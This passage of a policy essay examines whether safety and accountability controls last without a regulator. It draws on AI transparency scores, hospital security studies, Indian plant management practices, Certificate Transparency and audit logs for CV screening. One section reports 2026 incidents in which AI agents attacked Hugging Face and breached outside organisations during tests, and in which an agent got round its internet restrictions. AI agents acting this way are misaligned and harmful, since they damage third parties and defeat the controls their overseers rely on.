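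As with the New York audits, a company may have kept its commitments even if no public document shows it. The White House could have reduced this problem by asking the companies to report on their progress, but it created no way to monitor them. The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, because a company that was already testing its models before 2023 and continued scored the same as one that started because of the commitments.

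On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. The revocation did not cancel the voluntary commitments. The scoring stopped three weeks before the revocation, so repeating it with the same indicators could show how companies' behaviour changed afterwards. It is harder to establish what happened to the reports to the government, because they were never public.

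### What developers stopped disclosing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers a different measure that extends past that date. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, on how much they disclose about data, computing power, risks and use. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025.

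Part of that fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But scores also fell for developers included the year before, by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. Scores for Google, Anthropic and Amazon fell by two to six points, which the new indicators alone might explain.

The way companies cooperated also changed. In 2024 developers sent the researchers reports that often included new information. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. This may explain some of Mistral's decline, but not Meta's or OpenAI's, since neither was among the six.

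The clearest case of a dropped practice, though a small one, comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it did not, even though it still had one of the three highest scores. It had presumably already done most of the work of learning how to produce the figures, but stopping took no effort, as with the doctors' tick boxes.

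IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. IBM and the other two top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. This fits the idea that customers can do part of a regulator's job, but these are only three companies, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as business-focused, scored far lower. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

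The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can prevent the worst secrecy, but the whole group can still become less transparent because each company only has to keep up with the others.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

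Companies can also revise the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was an open change to a written rule, like the Washington police's narrower reporting orders, and anyone can compare the two versions.

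Yet within six months Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their training, though no law required it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests. Both companies then restricted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report from September.

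| Company | Preceding incident | What the company paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations | Outside hacking tests and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
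| OpenAI | An agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date given |

Reuters reported that OpenAI also tightened its internal controls and, in August, stopped any work on Astra, its then unreleased flagship model, that did not meet them. The incident may not have been its only reason, since the company had just said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking ability in its own safety framework. The reason for the September pause is also somewhat uncertain, because the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites.

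These accounts of restraint come from the companies themselves. A company can easily announce a pause that outsiders would struggle to verify. Still, delaying a major training run is expensive, and both companies admitted to embarrassing failures in the process, so their accounts deserve more weight than a general statement that safety comes first.

Anthropic's summer 2026 pause is less at odds with its February revision than it first appears. A company can end a pause after an incident whenever it likes, whereas a pledge commits it in advance, even when keeping the pledge would help a competitor. Anthropic's main competitor was also pausing that summer, so each company risked losing less ground by stopping. The pauses are therefore little evidence of what either company would do if its rival kept going.

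### Does pressure from an incident last longer than pressure from a law?

A control added after an incident such as a break-in might survive when rules are postponed or repealed, because legislators can't undo the incident. Engineers also learn about their own systems from an incident, so a control they add afterwards may be one they need for their work. In the two-threshold model, the incident raises their estimate of B, the control's yearly value to the company, and a change in the law doesn't reverse that.

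But people forget incidents, and staff leave. If Rasmussen is right about gradual drift, an incident makes a company more careful for a few years at most, and managers will start cutting controls after enough months without another. Pauses are the least durable control because they are temporary by design, so their lasting effect depends on which restrictions remain when training resumes. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions through a route that any safeguards added by then had not closed.

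Incidents also bring legal and commercial pressure. A company whose agents have attacked another business may fear a lawsuit, a new law or the loss of customers. If its controls survive, that may be because its engineers learned a lasting lesson or because its lawyers are still worried. The survival of Cincinnati's police reform is hard to explain for the same reason. The reform began after riots, but it also had a complaints authority that remained in place.

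Three months is too short to settle any of this. The information that would help is fairly ordinary, and the companies probably have much of it already:

- the number of agent sessions each month, and how many of them the company monitored;
- how many alerts a person reviewed, and how quickly;
- how many exceptions managers granted to the new restrictions;
- the date of every change to a control, with the name of the person who approved it.

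A researcher could then plot these figures for at least two years after an incident, as the healthcare studies did with indicators after payment ended. The researcher would also need similar figures for controls that companies had built for a legal deadline that later moved, such as logs finished for August 2026, to compare the two. Each new incident would restart that period, so companies with one serious failure would be more informative than those with several. It would also help if an outside party collected the data, since a company whose controls were weakening would have a good reason to stop publishing.

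The counts matter as much as the percentages. If a company monitored 95% of 100,000 agent sessions in one month and 90% of 300,000 a year later, its coverage would seem to have slipped only slightly, but the number of unmonitored sessions would have risen from 5,000 to 30,000.

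## Design choices that keep a control working without a regulator

If companies run a control better when they have chosen it themselves, the EU's postponement may do less harm than it appears to. Computer security in American hospitals provides some evidence on this. Federal law sets a minimum level of security, each hospital decides how much more to buy, and breaches of patients' data become public.

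### Voluntary and mandated security in hospitals

In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson summarises a study that he and Kwon published in 2014. They examined 2,386 hospitals over five years (2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*). They separated security products that a hospital bought before any breach from those it bought in response to one, and used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of breaches.

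Purchases made before a breach were associated with fewer breaches than purchases made after one, and were more cost-effective. But they had less effect where hospitals were under outside pressure, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investment achieves more than involuntary investment. Their results also give some reason to doubt that incidents produce the best controls, since a hospital that buys software after a breach may focus on preventing a repeat of that attack. However, hospitals were not assigned to buy early or late, so those that bought early may have been better run in other ways.

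Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied whether hospitals that adopt technology mainly for show, called symbolic adopters, get less protection from it. They followed up to 5,882 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls and encryption, each one used. Nobody can observe symbolic adoption directly, so they used a model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. More security technology was associated with rising risk in the group they labelled symbolic, while risk was roughly flat after 2006 in the group they labelled substantive. Small, old and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters, and teaching hospitals were less likely.

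The labels "symbolic" and "substantive" are an interpretation, since the data contain nothing about motives. The model grouped hospitals by their breach histories, so the higher number of breaches among symbolic adopters partly reflects how the groups were formed. By 2013 the symbolic group's estimated yearly risk was about 38 percentage points above the other group's, but only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group can hardly include more than one hospital in twenty. Even among substantive adopters, more technology did not reduce breaches, though hospitals with more detection software may simply discover more of them.

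Angst and colleagues also cite earlier work by Levin, who found that hospitals facing active inspection and enforcement were more likely to put quality programmes into practice. Outside pressure may therefore strengthen a control when inspectors check how hospitals use it, but weaken it when hospitals only have to buy it. That would reconcile the findings, but neither security study tested it.

A manager can change how a control fits into her company's work, even though she can't change why the company adopted it. Some ways of fitting it in seem to last longer than others.

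### Daily use by the operator

People who use a control every day notice when it breaks and have a reason to repair it. The best test of how far this protects a control comes from textile plants near Mumbai, where a randomised experiment changed management practices that nobody outside the firms required. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years later. The details here come from the longer working paper (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018).

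In 2008 consultants spent a month in each of 20 plants and recommended changes from a list of 38 management practices. In 14 of the plants, chosen at random by firm, they stayed another four months to help introduce the changes. These 14 plants went from using 25% of the practices to 60%, while the six that received only recommendations went from 28% to 40%. When the researchers returned in 2017, the figures had fallen to 46% and 32%. The share had dropped in all 14 plants, but together they had lost only about 40% of their gain, less than the researchers and consultants had predicted.

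What the plants kept and dropped is more revealing than the averages:

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
| Checking daily why machines stopped | 13 | 1 |
| Daily efficiency meetings with the production team | 19 | 3 |
| Checking defects daily | 16 | 6 |
| Analysing defects and planning a response | 14 | 7 |
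| Daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Displaying procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
| Displaying written procedures for weaving | 7 | 7 |

The practices that lasted were mostly those whose absence would quickly have disrupted production. Daily use alone did not protect a practice, since managers dropped daily defect checks far more often than daily checks on machine stoppages. A stopped loom makes no cloth, so someone has to deal with it that day, but a manager can put off thinking about defects for a week without any obvious loss.

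Every plant that began recording defects by type still did so in 2017, but half of those that had analysed the records and acted on them no longer did. Similarly, an employer that logs its CV screening will probably keep the log going after its staff stop reading it.

The displayed procedures disappeared almost completely, which is the reverse of symbolic compliance. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that the visible form of a control should outlast its substance only if outsiders are looking for it. Nobody outside these plants was looking, and displaying the procedures did not help production.

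### Work that stops without the control

A database typically writes each change to a log before making it, because it needs the log to recover after a crash. Its engineers can't remove the log without redesigning the database. An AI vendor can create a similar dependence by having its system log each action before taking it and block the action if the entry can't be saved.

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a file used to verify a website's identity, issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the break-in as a warning that led to the logs.

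The authority submits each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The authority normally puts the receipts inside the certificate, and the browser checks for them when someone visits the website. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate with embedded receipts to have them from two different logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. If a certificate has too few receipts, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning. Website owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested.

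A certificate authority can skip the logs without breaking Chrome's rules, but its certificates "will simply fail to validate", so they are of little use to a website. In the two-threshold model, the authority's chance p of losing something is close to 100%, so a loss F as small as one unhappy customer can be enough to deter it. A regulator that catches 3% of offenders needs much larger fines to have the same effect.

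Google applied the requirement to new certificates from Symantec, a large authority, from June 2016, and to all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018 (Google's *Certificate Transparency*). Most website owners don't need to do anything, because nearly every authority now includes the receipts automatically (Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*). But logging remained optional in practice for certificates that did not have to work in a browser. DigiCert, another large authority, acknowledges that some customers asked it to keep their certificates out of the logs for branding, privacy or security reasons. It set 1 June 2026 as the date to start logging all its new public certificates.

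The dependence can also fail. A copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs stops checking for receipts, partly so that outdated browsers don't hinder the adoption of new logs. Company administrators can switch the check off for chosen websites or issuers. Some applications outside the browser rely on a frozen list that includes two imitation logs whose keys anyone can download. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, any certificate can then pass the check without appearing in a real log, so the check still runs but no longer protects anyone.

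Certificate Transparency has lasted without a government regulator, but it has still been enforced. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) lets Google stop trusting a certificate authority that fails to meet its requirements, and few authorities could survive losing that trust. This is better evidence for automatic checks by a powerful outsider than for leaving companies to themselves.

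### Scheduled exercise

Proof tests and seeded cases find faults that ordinary work doesn't reveal, but someone still has to run them. A fixed date makes that more likely, especially if the result is public. From 15 March 2027, Google will require certificate authorities to show that they can issue certificates automatically. They will have to renew test certificates at least every 30 days and use them on public websites. If an authority stops renewing them, anyone can see the expired certificate. This is an example of good design, but there are no results yet to show that it works.

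Cloudflare, which provides security services for websites, discovered in 2025 that its alerts had missed twelve unauthorized certificates for its address 1.1.1.1. The address belongs to a service that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued the certificates between February 2024 and August 2025, apparently while testing its own system. All the records were in the public logs. Cloudflare sells its customers alerts for this problem, but its own alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It would probably have found the gap if it had issued itself a test certificate for 1.1.1.1 and waited for the alert.

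An exercise fails when it tests only what is easy to test. For example, a monthly check that the alert system is running would have found nothing wrong at Cloudflare. An exercise also fails when nobody has to act on a bad result, as seems to have happened with some of Pittsburgh's station inspections.

### Removal that needs someone else's consent

The Washington police could narrow their reporting rules by issuing their own order. If they had needed the complaints office to agree, they might still have narrowed the rules, but somebody would have had to explain why. Requiring a second party's consent makes removing a control slower and more visible, which raises R in the model.

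Certificate authorities can't drop logging for browser certificates on their own, because browser makers decide which certificates their software accepts. A forum of authorities and browser makers sets the industry's broader baseline rules by consensus, and Google cannot grant exceptions to them. This prevents any one company from exempting itself, though Google can still change the conditions for its own browser.

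A good design lets the operator strengthen a control alone but requires a second party's consent to weaken it. The second party must have something to lose if the control disappears. A vendor and an employer facing the same discrimination claim, for example, might readily agree to shorten the log. Requiring consent for every change can also preserve a harmful rule. In Pittsburgh, a union contract requires the city to destroy certain complaint files, so the city presumably can't stop without reopening the agreement.

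### A named owner and a budget

In the Indian plants that had the consultants' full help, managers had dropped practices by 2017 in 16.7% of the cases the researchers tracked. Managers or directors attributed more than half of this (9.9 points) to the arrival of a new plant manager. Across all the plants, 3.6% of practices were dropped because directors had less time, often because of other business. These are the firms' own explanations, but a regression also linked new managers to larger losses in the treated firms.

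A control needs an owner to defend it when money is short, but if the owner is one named person, the control may lapse when that person leaves. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest writing the duty into the job description, training a deputy, and having the new manager run the control before the old one leaves, though the study did not test these remedies.

Directors also copied the practices they liked to other plants in their firms, where the consultants had never worked. Those plants were still using about 47% of the practices in 2017, much the same as in 2011, though they had dropped some and added others. An interested director can therefore keep practices going without consultants, but a director who takes up another business may stop asking about them.

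A control's budget matters for similar reasons. Some of the hospital units that tracked hand-washing stopped when the money ran out, usually after a year. An owner who has to request new money every January must justify the control each time, often with no recent accident to point to. If the cost is part of the product's ordinary running budget, the funding continues unless someone proposes removing it.

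### Outsiders who keep asking

An outsider who regularly asks to see a record gives the operator a reason to keep it readable, even if the outsider has no legal powers. In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) wrote to a public mailing list on 3 September 2025 that three of the 1.1.1.1 certificates were still valid. Cloudflare began investigating within the hour. It had received two private reports earlier that week but misjudged both.

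Cloudflare admitted that it had "failed three times" to monitor its certificates. Its system ignored certificates for IP addresses, its filters removed too little for staff to keep up with manual reviews, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because the alerts were too noisy. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Outside scrutiny partly succeeded in this case. Outsiders noticed the certificates, but only about eighteen months after the first was issued. A public log lets anyone look but doesn't make anyone responsible for looking. Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina logged the certificates, since outsiders would otherwise have had no record to find. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for log receipts.

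### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers, insurers and courts can also demand working controls when a regulator can't. In the model, they add to pF, the expected loss from not having the control. Like a regulator, though, they are outside enforcers, and their pressure can lapse.

Customers are the most direct of the three. An employer could ask its vendor each year for the complete records of five randomly chosen applicants, including rejected ones. This request takes little effort to make and is hard to satisfy with a paper log. It works only if the employer has the expertise to judge the answer and would change vendors over a bad one. Some employers may also prefer not to have a clear record of their own rejections.

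Courts will soon have a stronger role in some cases. Bauer notes that EU countries must bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume, unless the company proves otherwise, that a product was defective or caused the harm. Courts can do this, for example, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the case. Without a log, a medical system's vendor might struggle to rebut that presumption, so its own lawyers have a reason to want one.

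The directive gives a rejected job applicant much less protection. It covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but a lost job opportunity or discrimination doesn't by itself give her a claim. The EU had also planned a law to make AI harms easier to prove in other civil cases, but the Commission dropped that proposal from its work programme in February 2025. Applicants still depend mainly on discrimination, data-protection and labour law.

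Insurers can require a control as a condition of cover, much as a fire insurer can require sprinklers. But according to Bauer, insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to inspect the controls against it. The exclusions also leave companies to pay for their own failures. That may make a cautious company more careful, but it may change little for a small vendor that a large claim would bankrupt anyway. How the exclusions apply to a system that only scores CVs depends on their wording.

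Bauer argues that until late 2027, only contracts could settle whether a human fallback is real. Suppose a recruitment firm that uses AI promises an employer that its staff will catch the system's errors. The employer can't see whether the staff are able to do this, but it can ask for a large payment if they fail. A firm whose staff rarely catch errors would have to pay too often, so only a firm with a real fallback should be willing to sign.

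The payment has to be larger than the loss because the employer won't always be able to prove a failure. If the work is worth v and the chance of proving a failure is θ, the payment must be at least v/θ. For work worth €100,000 and a 50% chance of proof, that is at least €200,000. The firm must also have that much money, and a court must enforce the clause. Courts in many countries reduce contractual penalties that far exceed the actual loss. If a court allowed only €100,000, the employer would be undercompensated on average, and a firm with no real fallback could then afford to make the same promise.

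An audit trail would make such promises easier to enforce. If a good log raised the chance of proof from 50% to 80%, the necessary payment would fall to €125,000. The log would help show whether the override path works, and the firm would have a commercial reason to keep it.

Bauer's argument is theoretical, and he sells compliance advice. He calibrated the model from legal sources instead of estimating it from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised preserving human fallback as an interest that justifies a larger payment. He acknowledges that parties can avoid much of the problem by writing the fallback into the contract as a main duty instead of a penalty. For example, an employer could make part of the fee payable only after the recruiters pass a quarterly round of seeded cases. But the applicant isn't a party to that contract and can't insist on the tests.

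### The choices applied to CV screening

The finished log is worth €60,000 a year to the vendor in the earlier example. It costs €100,000 a year to run and €50,000 to remove, and interest is 10%, so without enforcement the log would have to be worth €95,000 a year for the vendor to keep it. The figures below are also invented, but they show how each design choice would affect that decision.

| Design choice | Example | Change in the model |
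|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Support staff answer employers' questions from the log | B rises from 60 to 75 |
| Dependence | The recruiter's screen shows only scores that are already in the log | R rises by 200, and outages add 5 to C |
| Scheduled exercise | Staff retrieve an old record every month | C rises by 5, and faults that would reduce B come to light |
| Consent | The vendor needs its customers' agreement to remove a field | R rises by 100 |
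| Owner and budget | One manager answers for the log and has a trained deputy | No direct change, but someone argues for the full value of B |
| Outsiders who ask | Customers request sample records each year | pF rises from 0 to 10 |

With all six design choices, the log is worth 75 + 10 = 85 a year to the vendor. It costs 110 a year to run, and removing it would cost 350, equivalent to 35 a year. The vendor therefore keeps the log, because its value exceeds the threshold of 110 − 35 = 75. No single choice would have been enough. Raising the removal cost, R, helps particularly little, since each additional 100 lowers the threshold by only 10.

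The six choices don't give a vendor without a log enough reason to build one. If construction still cost 400, the threshold for building would be 110 + 40 = 150, well above 85. High removal costs may also discourage the vendor from starting, because it could be left with a log that nobody needs. The six choices are best suited to controls that companies had already built for August 2026.

These design choices also protect the log better than the override. The vendor's software can hold back every rejection email until a recruiter has opened the file, but she can still open 120 files in ten minutes and read none of them. Seeded cases are needed to show whether she noticed anything. Her authority to override needs a different kind of support, such as a manager who accepts that careful reviews take time.

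### When the operator's interest is the wrong one

The main objection to relying on engineering-driven controls is that engineers who build a control for their own purposes may also remove it when it no longer suits them, especially if it slows work down. Cloudflare had the expertise, the tools and an obvious interest in protecting its own address, but noisy alerts kept it from using those tools fully. In the Indian study, firms dropped 4.2% of practices because they decided the practices weren't worth it, and some of those decisions were probably right.

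Failing closed intensifies this conflict. If the log breaks on the last day of a recruitment campaign, an engineer will want to let scoring continue without it. The vendor could allow a bypass that expires after a day, records who opened it and alerts the customer. Chrome's 70-day rule fails open, switching off its check if updates stop arriving. For some systems a bypass is essential. A hospital shouldn't lose an urgent diagnosis because a disk is full, and may need to keep a paper record for those hours.

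A control can also survive but work against the people it affects. Suppose the log records how long a recruiter spends on each CV. An investigator could use this to find rejections that nobody really reviewed. The employer could use the same field every day to find slow recruiters and hurry them up. That daily use would keep the field from being removed, but the hurried recruiters would review applicants less carefully.

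The fields that only outsiders need are also still at risk of removal. In the earlier example, recruiters' names and protection against editing cost the vendor 30 a year more than they are worth to it, so without enforcement it would keep them only if removing them alone cost at least 300. The vendor could raise that cost by using the recruiter's identity in the same step that releases a decision, so that the software can't send a rejection without it. But it would do this only if it wanted to protect the applicant or a customer insisted.

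Certificate Transparency shows that a control can last even when it mainly benefits outsiders. Its logs expose mistakes by the authorities that submit certificates to them, and some of the authorities' customers wanted their certificates left out. Chrome offers no way to hide website names in public certificates, because dishonest authorities could also use it. The logs survive because the visitor's browser, which neither the authority nor the website controls, rejects certificates that haven't been logged.

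Job applicants have no equivalent of that browser. An employer could set its mail server to block any rejection email that lacks a receipt from an outside log, but it could also remove that rule when it became inconvenient. A job platform that carried both applications and replies would be harder to bypass, but it would need a reason to side with applicants, and employers usually pay for the platform.
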